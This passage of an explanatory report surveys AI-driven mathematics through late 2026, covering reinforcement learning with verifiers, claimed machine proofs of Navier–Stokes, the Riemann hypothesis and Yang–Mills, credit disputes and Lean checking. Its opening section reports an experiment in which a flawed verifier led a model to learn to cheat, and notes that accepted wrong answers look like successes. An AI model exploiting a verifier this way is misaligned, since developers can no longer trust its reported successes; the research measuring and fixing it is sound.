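Their training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the verifier. With the original verifier, the reward and the score on renamed trains rose together until about step 250, then separated, with a gap of about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. When the verifier renamed the trains during training, the gap stayed near zero. The flaw in the original verifier was therefore enough to make this model learn to cheat, and fixing that flaw alone prevented it.

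Other studies have found RLVR to be more robust. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two competing accounts. In one, RLVR tolerates a verifier's mistakes and any cheating comes from the base model. In the other, RLVR amplifies even a trace of cheating. Both could be right in different conditions. Random mistakes mostly reward no particular behaviour, but if the verifier always accepts a certain wrong answer, the model can learn to produce it.

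Developers can't tell from the training record which has happened. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record doesn't help detect wrong answers that the verifier accepted, because it lists them as successes, just like right answers. Someone has to check a sample of answers independently. In a small simulated decision problem, feeding such checks back into training reduced cheating and increased the number of correct answers.

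### Limits of the method and limits of the experiments

Some of these limits come from the method, so a larger model would still have them. It would need easier problems that lead up to the hard ones, and it would learn from any wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If it graded its own work, it couldn't correct a mistake it makes consistently. In Lean, the kernel checks the proofs and accepts almost no wrong ones.

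We can probably learn much less about what larger systems can do from the points at which gains stopped. In the R-Diverse experiments, the solver trained for only 15 steps per round, or 45 steps over three rounds. Pu and colleagues used one small model and started with 32 tasks. By contrast, AlphaProof had 80 million statements and improved steadily.

The loss of rare solutions is harder to classify. Yue and colleagues saw it in models of every size they tested and with six training algorithms, but those models were small by current standards. The loss also depends on the training method. Bailey and colleagues reduced it by training the solver only on correct proofs of problems it got right at most half the time, so that it didn't practise what it already did well.

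Frontier laboratories have far more computing power and may have overcome some of these problems, but they publish little about how they train their models. Outsiders can rarely compare a leading model with its own base model, so they can't tell how much of its ability came from self-training.

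## Have AI systems surpassed human mathematicians?

The laboratories keep much of their training secret, but other people can check the proofs they publish. Between July 2025 and November 2026, the laboratories' systems went from school contests to two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

### From contests to open problems

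In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver-medal score, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the minimum for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Both failed to solve the last of the six problems, which a few students solved, so the models matched strong contestants but did not beat the best ones.

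FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, has much harder problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026. It then solved the only problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but those errors can explain only a small part of the rise.

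All these problems already had known answers. The first claims about open problems were modest. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reported that the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt credited GPT-5 with solving an open problem in algebraic geometry, though the solution had not yet been peer reviewed. According to Lean's list of milestones, DeepMind announced in May 2026 that a new system, AlphaProof Nexus, had autonomously solved nine problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

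A more famous Erdős problem fell the same month. Place n points on a sheet of paper and count the pairs that are exactly one unit apart. On a suitable square grid, doubling the number of points slightly more than doubles the number of pairs. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, which means that the extra gain per doubling must shrink towards zero as n grows. An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements for which it doesn't shrink. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* gives an estimate by Will Sawin of Princeton University that the gain is about 1% per doubling. The number of pairs then grows like

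n^(1 + δ), where 2^δ ≈ 1.01, so δ ≈ 0.014

The best upper limit known, from 1984, is n^(4/3). It would allow a gain of 26% per doubling, so nobody yet knows the true maximum.

The model built its arrangements with algebraic number theory, which few people had thought to apply to points on a page. Thomas Bloom, one of nine outside mathematicians who verified and shortened the proof, explained why people had missed it. Someone would have had to spend serious time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong, try to extend his grid to other number systems, and know a specialised theory well, which is a rare combination even though each part is within human reach.

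In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten more results that an internal version of Astra had produced. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. OpenAI first said that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

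### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The first Millennium problem that an AI system solved concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f and ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how strongly internal friction evens out the motion) and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the fluid's acceleration. The second equation means that the fluid cannot be compressed. The prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time (called blow-up).

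A simpler equation shows what blow-up is and why the force must be restricted. If y′ = y² and y starts at 1, then y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. With a force, the equation is y′ = y² + f, and any chosen y satisfies it if f is set to y′ − y². For y = 2/(1 − t), however, f would have to be −2/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite at t = 1. The prize problem rules this out by requiring a smooth force. OpenAI's system therefore had to find a flow in which the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms grow without limit but cancel to leave a smooth force.

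The solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches into a thin strand, moving faster as it shrinks. Its energy stays finite because the fast-moving region becomes so small.

The official problem has four versions, and proving any of them solves it. Under versions A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in a space that repeats periodically (B). Under versions C and D, a flow can blow up in those same two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed. OpenAI's system proved C and D. The fluid in its proof starts at rest and moves only because of the force, so the proof leaves open whether a fluid with no outside force can blow up.

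### 10,000 agents in 88 hours

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company produced the proof. OpenAI had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, its researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Each agent was a copy of the model that could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other agents in its group.

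The researchers gave versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler problem for about 50 hours and found that an Euler flow can blow up even with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They asked different groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. When a version of the model with more training was ready, they switched the agents to it.

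A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on 5 September, roughly 88 hours after the first agents started. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, or 13 million per agent. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

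So OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, the versions and when to concentrate on one of them. They also decided how groups would share ideas, though OpenAI says the ideas came from the agents' own intermediate results.

The Lean proof is strong evidence that the theorem is true, but weaker evidence that the paper OpenAI published with it is correct. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found in October that the two don't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

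### The dispute over credit

OpenAI says it later realised that the rumours concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The two had worked together privately for a year, using Claude and OpenAI's models. On 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement, they posted proofs that solutions to several fluid equations, including Euler's, can blow up under a smooth outside force. Their approach built on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

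*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI had heard of the pair's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the company's. He said OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method, although Howlett notes that the Navier–Stokes proof follows a method similar to the pair's. Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Forkast.

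OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, and that it did not access any specific user data to solve the problem. It says de-identified data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it can't rule this out. It acknowledges that the pair's result on the Euler equations with a force came first.

The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. The similarity in method could have an innocent explanation, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was already public and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. But OpenAI started because of the rumour, so the AI system didn't find a neglected problem on its own. The mathematician Terence Tao saw no fundamental obstacle to extending Alpöge and Buckmaster's approach to Navier–Stokes, so mathematicians working with AI might have solved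 the problem soon anyway. In remarks that Willison quotes, Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising ideas if a mere rumour can set off a massive AI effort.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. One form of it uses a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to X, in which each prime p and each power of p adds log p. Up to 10, the numbers 2, 4 and 8 add log 2 each, 3 and 9 add log 3 each, and 5 and 7 add log 5 and log 7, for a total of about 7.8. Up to 100 the total is about 94. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the gap between this total and X never grows much faster than √X.

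Alpöge's starting point was a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a similar problem in a simpler setting. To limit the number N of solutions to an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and whose first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. Each solution then counts as m zeros. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counted this way, so

mN ≤ d, and therefore N ≤ d/m

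The method depends on the multiplicity, m. With d = 120, there can be at most 12 solutions if m = 10, but up to 120 if m = 1. The method doesn't carry over directly to the primes because there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

In the note accompanying the proof, Alpöge describes what he and Claude each contributed. He recognised that an argument OpenAI had published was Stepanov's method without multiplicity. He steered the work towards combining two ideas he had seen in a toy version of the problem, and then towards the corresponding situation in the real problem. This led to theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another with a different kind of symmetry. Each lift in a chain mimics extra multiplicity.

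Claude proposed making the chain √X lifts long for a count up to X, which means 1,000 lifts in a row for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November.

This record is much less complete than OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, and Alpöge's note doesn't specify the computing used or the version of Claude. He says the proof needed both contributors, so it shows what an exceptional mathematician can do with Claude rather than what Claude can do alone.

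### Checking 17 million lines

Alpöge released the proof only in Lean, as a library of 17 million lines. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof after four checks.

They first confirmed that the statement was right. Mathlib already contained one that specialists had carefully vetted:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
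  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum has no value. The points where the function equals zero determine how far the count of primes differs from X. The statement in the Lean code is that every such point, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. It excludes s = 1, where the function has no true value.

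Next, dozens of people compiled the library without errors and obtained the same raw proof file. Two independent tools then compared the theorem in that file with Mathlib's statement, in case the library contained a proof of something else under the same name.

Finally, several proof checkers accepted every step. Using more than one matters because Lean itself can have bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) had described a bug that let a tiny bogus proof of Fermat's last theorem pass in every stable version up to 4.33.1. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. All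 the checkers worked on an exported copy, so any malicious code in the library couldn't interfere.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic added further support on 25 November by publishing two shorter versions of the proof. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran several checkers on the 76,000-line version and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that this version replaces some parts of the original with entirely different arguments. We can be about as sure of the theorem as of anything in mathematics, although no mathematician had yet read the whole proof.

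The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The delay is therefore no sign that the institute doubts the proof. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

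### How well other claims have held up

Most of the other large claims have been checked much less. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI said the others could contain errors, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

On 26 October OpenAI announced solutions to three more famous problems, including the Kakeya conjecture. The conjecture grew out of the question of how little area a thin needle needs to turn around. In its modern form, the conjecture is that any set containing a unit line segment in every direction has the same dimension as the space around it. Mathematicians had proved this in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claimed a proof for any number of dimensions.

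Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of simple conditions. The hypothesis is that, for some constant δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every case of 3-SAT in fewer than about 2^(δn) steps. If it is false, some algorithm beats that bound for every δ > 0. An algorithm that took 2^√n steps would be enough to disprove the hypothesis, though it would not be fast in the usual sense. OpenAI released its model's output on both problems so that experts could begin to study it, but the release alone is not enough to treat either problem as settled.

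The third claim concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The Millennium problem requires a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved only that the theory exists. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They had checked that about a million lines of Lean matched the problem, but said of the written proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They released the written proof later that month, after being criticised for withholding it.

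The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* disputes that this is half of the prize problem. It argues that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the official text excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties. Roughly, such a proof shows that some sequence of approximations approaches a limit, but other sequences might approach different limits. For example, in the list 1, −1, 1, −1, ..., taking every second number starting with the first gives a limit of 1, while taking the rest gives −1. Lean can't resolve this, because the dispute is about which theorem the prize problem asks for. OpenAI also claimed a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles. A later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, objects that OpenAI's construction has no Higgs field, an essential part of that model.

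In December, Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had proved the three-dimensional case of Hadwiger's conjecture, that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it. A cube needs all eight, because no smaller copy can cover two of its corners. Researchers at Google and the University of Illinois said that people played a minimal part, and a second Gemini-based system wrote the proof in Lean.

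| Result | Main evidence | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Vetted statement, many checkers, a second version | Almost certain |
| Unit distance | Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof | Almost certain |
| Navier–Stokes, with a force | Lean proof, though the paper doesn't match it | Very likely |
| Yang–Mills, existence only | Lean proof, and a committee checked the statement | Theorem likely, its meaning disputed |
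| Hadwiger, three dimensions | Lean proof by a second AI system | Likely, but recent |
| October manuscripts | Lean proofs for many | Varies by manuscript |
| Kakeya and Exponential Time Hypothesis | OpenAI published the model's output | Unsettled |
| VP ≠ VNP | Lean proof, definitions awaiting expert review | Unsettled |

### Whether the problems favour machines

A laboratory can try many problems and announce only the ones that its system solves. Willison noted that OpenAI published the cost of its ten successes in August but not how many other problems it had spent similar sums on and failed to solve. Without that number, nobody can calculate a success rate. OpenAI's September effort is more informative because it covered all the open Millennium problems and solved only one outright. But the researchers moved agents away from the others early, so we don't know how much progress they would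 have made with more time.

Vishnu Jejjala, a theoretical physicist in South Africa, makes a different objection in HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*. He thinks the Yang–Mills problem suited a language model because its target was fixed, a strategy existed and a computer could check the answer line by line. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, told Mint that the proof built on techniques from the 1980s, and that no such techniques exist for the mass gap.

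The Riemann hypothesis is the best reply to Jejjala's objection. The blogger thezvi argues that it was reasonable to suspect AI of solving famous problems that happened to be easy for machines, but that people had named this one in advance more often than any other. It also had no established strategy, so many experts had avoided working on it directly. This largely answers the charge of choosing problems after the fact, but not the rest of the objection, because the hypothesis was still a precise statement whose proof a kernel could check, and Alpöge supplied much of the strategy.

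Alexei Khokhlov of the Russian Academy of Sciences made the same distinction, telling Nakanune.ru that AI solves problems people have posed but has yet to show that it can formulate scientific problems of its own. So AI systems, often with people guiding them, now solve some precisely stated problems that no human expert had been able to solve, but they are still far from surpassing mathematicians at deciding what to study or building a theory that others can use.

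### What caused the results

Self-training, human mathematics, large searches and human direction could each have contributed. The laboratories have disclosed very different amounts about them.

| Possible cause | Navier–Stokes | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Self-training | New model still in training, method undisclosed | Internal version of Claude, method undisclosed |
| Human mathematics | Stored copy of the internet, approach similar to earlier human work | Stepanov's method, theta lifts |
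| Search | About 10,000 agents and 130 billion tokens | Undisclosed |
| Human direction | Choice of problems, versions and when to share ideas | Choice of approach and of the toy problem |

The routes these systems took clearly depended on human mathematics. The unit distance proof relied on number theory that people had developed over decades, and two of the August results used recent papers. This doesn't make the results less new, since human mathematicians build on earlier work too. But it means there hasn't been an AlphaZero moment in the strict sense of superhuman skill learned with no human data.

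Large searches help because many attempts together can solve a problem that a single attempt would almost never solve, and agents that share partial results might do even better. But large searches probably aren't the whole explanation. The August solutions cost only about $2,000 in tokens, so not every advance needed thousands of agents.

Self-training probably caused much of the improvement. Developers had also trained earlier models on a great deal of human mathematics and could have run many copies of them, so neither was new in 2026. OpenAI reported a "step change" in its internal model's performance before it launched the Navier–Stokes effort, and it had relied heavily on reinforcement learning for o3. But it hasn't said how much of the newer model's training was reinforcement learning, or whether a larger network or better data caused the step change. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has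 published a comparison of its model before and after self-training with the same agents, tools and budget.

Self-training AI systems have therefore probably surpassed human mathematicians at proving and refuting precisely stated conjectures, in the loose sense that lets self-training start from a model that has learned from human text. The Navier–Stokes proof is better evidence for this than the more famous Riemann proof, because OpenAI's researchers mostly managed the search for the Navier–Stokes proof, whereas Alpöge also guided the mathematics of the Riemann proof.

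## Can mathematicians learn from machine-found proofs?

Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within days, although none of them had read all of it. Computers had helped produce earlier proofs that nobody could fully check by hand, but mathematicians took years to be sure those proofs were correct.

### Earlier proofs by computer

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map if neighbouring countries must have different colours. They listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries, showed that every map contains at least one of them, and used a computer to check that the smallest map needing five colours could not contain any. Another group cut the list to 633 arrangements in the 1990s, and Georges Gonthier announced a formal proof in 2005. Nobody has yet found a proof short enough to check by hand.

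In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more than about 74% of space. The proof relied on huge computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were 99% certain that it was right. Hales and his colleagues then formalized the proof to remove the remaining doubt, and finished in 2014.

The mathematician William Thurston argued in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that people were uneasy about the four colour theorem because they wanted to understand why it was true, and that few had doubted it. He thought that the purpose of mathematics is to advance human understanding, and that proving theorems is only one way to do this.

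Thurston had learned this from his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style that few people could learn from. Other mathematicians left the subject, partly because they thought he was finishing it off. When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his methods, and many people joined in. Rapid solutions can therefore drive mathematicians out of a field even when a human finds them.

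### A machine-found proof that people digested

Terence Tao uses the term "proof digestion" for reorganising and simplifying a proof, and connecting it to other mathematics, once people know it is correct. The clearest example so far is a smaller result about the zeta function. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of this function, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, lie on one vertical line, the critical line. Until August 2026, mathematicians had proved this for slightly more than 5/12 of these zeros. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) recounts how Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to raise the share to slightly more than 2/3.

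On 2 September, Youness Lamzouri published a shorter alternative to Claude's proof. In *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros*, Lamzouri (2026) calls Claude's proof technically intricate and says its main mechanism "is not immediately transparent". He replaced its elaborate system of matrices with a single inequality about Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions. This let him directly apply a known theorem about the spacing of zeros.

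The arithmetic behind the two-thirds can be put simply. Any zero off the critical line has a mirror image on the other side of the line, at the same height. A zero can also be repeated, like the zero of (x − 3)² at x = 3, and then it counts more than once at its height. So a zero that is alone at its height must be on the line and not repeated. Roughly speaking, the theorem about spacing implies that the number of zeros at a zero's height, including itself, is at most 1.3275 on average. Suppose a share s of the zeros are alone. Each of the rest has at least 2 zeros at its height, so the average is at least

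s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s

Since 2 − s can't exceed 1.3275, s is at least 0.6725, or 67.25% of the zeros.

Other mathematicians have built on this. In October Knausgård raised the figure to 67.35%, in a paper that *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites. Ye found another proof by combining ideas from earlier work by Bombieri and by Murty and Zaharescu, and asks whether someone could have done this 26 years before Claude. Ye's proof shows that people could understand why a machine-found theorem is true, and find more than one reason. It doesn't show that the result was easy to find, because it is much easier to see that old papers fit together when you know what they can be used to prove.

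The November proof then made the statement of this theorem almost redundant. The Riemann hypothesis implies that all of these zeros are on the line, and mathematicians had known since the 1970s that it also implies that at least 67.25% of them are not repeated. The August result is now valuable mostly for its methods, which supports Thurston's view of what proofs are for.

Some machine-found results give mathematicians much less to learn from. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists an announcement by Alpöge and colleagues that, with Claude's help, they had found Hadamard matrices in all twelve sizes below 2,000 for which none was known. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which multiplying any two rows entry by entry and adding up the results gives 0. For example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) form a Hadamard matrix, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. For the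 smallest of the missing sizes, 668, a laptop can check all 222,778 pairs of rows almost instantly. But the grid doesn't explain why a Hadamard matrix of that size exists, or how to find the next one.

### The Navier–Stokes paper and its code

OpenAI published a 166-page paper and Lean code for its Navier–Stokes result, but Anders Hansen's team found that the two don't contain the same argument. Mathematicians therefore can't use the code to be sure of the theorem and the paper to understand why it is true.

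Suppose someone published the Lean proof of the theorem about even numbers with the explanation that 2a + 2b is even because any two whole numbers add up to an even number. The kernel would accept the proof and the theorem would still be true, but the explanation would be false, since 1 + 2 = 3. An explanation about sorting coins into pairs would be correct, even though the Lean proof uses the distributive law.

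Hansen's finding therefore gives little reason to doubt that a fluid with a smooth outside force can blow up, and it doesn't prove that the paper is wrong. OpenAI suggests that its models found two different proofs. It may be right, and mathematicians would then have more to learn from. But the kernel's check doesn't support an argument that isn't in the code, so specialists have to check the paper as carefully as if there were no Lean proof. Until they have, a reader who follows all 166 pages may be learning something false.

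Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. They claim a fluid can blow up even with no outside force, a case OpenAI's proof had left open. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes their proof as heavily AI-assisted, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. They had been working on blow-up for a year before OpenAI's announcement, so their result isn't evidence that they learned from OpenAI's proof.

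### How the Riemann proof works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into one very hard estimate and two steps that are much better understood. The estimate is an upper bound on a weighted count of primes, and the other two steps show that this bound implies the hypothesis.

The count resembles the one in the last section, in which every prime p and every power of p added log p. Here each such number n, up to some limit y, adds (y/n − 1) log p. Subtracting the expected total leaves

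G(y) = Σ (y/n − 1) log p − y log y + (1 + γ)y

where γ is a constant, about 0.577. For y = 10, the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 add up to 9.11, and G(10) = 9.11 − 23.03 + 15.77, or about 1.86 before rounding. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) always stays within about 0.046√y of 1.84. At y = 10 it is allowed to differ by 0.15 and actually differs by 0.02.

A zero off the critical line would break this rule. For example, a zero with real part 0.6 would make G(y) swing up and down by amounts that grow like y^0.6, which is a hundred times larger than √y when y is 10²⁰. Because the swings go in both directions, it is enough to prove that G doesn't rise too high. The actual proof works with combinations of such counts and needs this upper limit only on certain long stretches of numbers.

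Any zero to the left of the critical line has a mirror image to the right of it. Once the proof has ruled out zeros on the right, there can't be any on the left either, and the hypothesis follows.

The hard part is the upper limit. The Czech site Root.cz, in Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, describes a central idea as a conflict between how divisible a mathematical object is and how large it can be. A textbook argument uses the same idea. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20, and this number has to be divisible by every prime between 10 and 20. It also has to be smaller than 4¹⁰, which is about a million. The product of those primes can't be larger than a number it divides, so

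log 11 + log 13 + log 17 + log 19 < 10 log 4

The left side is 10.7 and the right side is 13.9. The same argument shows that the total for the primes between any n and 2n is at most 1.39n, without anyone having to find those primes. The true total is close to n, so this limit is about 39% too high. The Riemann hypothesis requires an error of only about √n, which is 0.1% of n when n = 1,000,000.

Alpöge and Claude needed objects that are far more divisible for their size. They built them from theta functions and elliptic curves, and used the chain of √X theta lifts to increase the divisibility, much as Stepanov had used multiplicity. Naskręcki's guide lists several other advanced theories that the estimate depends on. The outline above shows why an upper limit would prove the hypothesis and what kind of argument might provide one, but not why this construction succeeds.

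### Thirteen days of digestion

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November. Siniša Slijepčević, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb, says in srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* that at least ten plain-language outlines appeared within 24 hours, including one by his own group. He estimates that they covered 15 to 20% of the proof and left out its central construction.

Michael Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) explains that the guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper limit like the one described above, and reduces that limit to thirteen hypotheses. It proves none of the thirteen outright, but works through the simplest case in full. A reader can follow the overall argument and leave the unproved hypotheses for later. The Lean proof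 is good reason to expect these hypotheses to hold, but only if each one matches what the code proves. The Navier–Stokes paper shows that such matches need checking.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau's team at Anthropic published its much shorter versions. Volunteers had already tried to shorten the original. ITHome reports that deleting unused code would have removed only about 8% of it, and that this reduced version never compiled. Sernau said he expanded all the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplified that, and then packed it up again. If one file converts feet to inches and another converts them back, nobody who reads only one of the files will see that both can be removed.

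Besides the 76,000-line version, Sernau's team released a more readable, documented one of about 300,000 lines. Only one of the original's roughly 175,000 files contained any comments. Compiling the original took 21 hours on a powerful server, while an ordinary computer can build the new version in one or two hours. The proof is now much easier to check, and its steps are easier to follow. But a short program can still be hard to understand, and the team said that no mathematician had read its version through.

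On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of some larger number systems, such as the numbers of the form a + b√2 and those of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. The extension is written in Lean but takes three outside results as given. According to Root.cz, an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and assumes only those three results, but someone still has to confirm that the code states them as they were published.

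Root.cz mentions two attempts to write out the whole argument, one of 1,687 pages and one by Naskręcki of 1,155 pages. Neither has had a full independent review by people. Slijepčević's group used several dozen AI agents for four days, and mathematicians guided them with hundreds of prompts. Most of the effort went into the central construction, which he calls the theta tower and says they had to work through layer by layer. He thinks it contains the most valuable ideas. The group also found that key steps use results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, whom the code doesn't mention. Slijepčević says a mathematician could now check the whole proof, but that it would probably take several years.

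Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published the shortest account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), on 2 December. It shows that a one-sided average of a weighted sum over certain primes would be enough to prove the hypothesis. The average uses only the values at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), the note is six pages long and gives the value at j⁴ a weight of 4j³. This is roughly the gap to the next fourth power, so the sparse values can stand in for all the numbers between them. A zero off the critical line would still show up in the average.

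Holtz states that she doesn't derive the arithmetic bound, which is the hardest part of the proof. Her note is short largely because it omits that derivation. Readers can still learn from it exactly what bound is needed, and anyone who finds an easier way to prove that bound will have a simpler proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### How much AI did the explaining

The same companies' models that find proofs also did much of the work of explaining this one.

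| Work | What people can gain from it | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Sernau's shorter code | Easier checking, and steps that are easier to follow | Claude wrote all the code and documentation |
| Full written versions | The steps, for a reader with years to spare | AI did much of the writing |
| Rubinstein's guide | The route, and part of why it works | Written with Claude, Codex and Gemini |
| Holtz's note | Why the upper limit implies the hypothesis | ChatGPT helped, according to MeteoWeb |
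| Axiom's extension | A use of the method elsewhere | Unclear |
| Lamzouri's proof of the August result | Why that result is true | None mentioned |

AI has also written popular explanations of mathematics. In *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, Dunn (2026) credits the model Fable 5.2 with writing an interactive introduction to the zeta function at his request.

Students can learn from an explanation written with AI help, just as they can learn from a textbook whoever wrote it. But a model's explanation of a correct proof can be wrong, and Lean can't check the prose. The writer may also not have learned much. A mathematician who spends a year simplifying a proof usually understands it by the end, but someone who spends four days directing agents may not.

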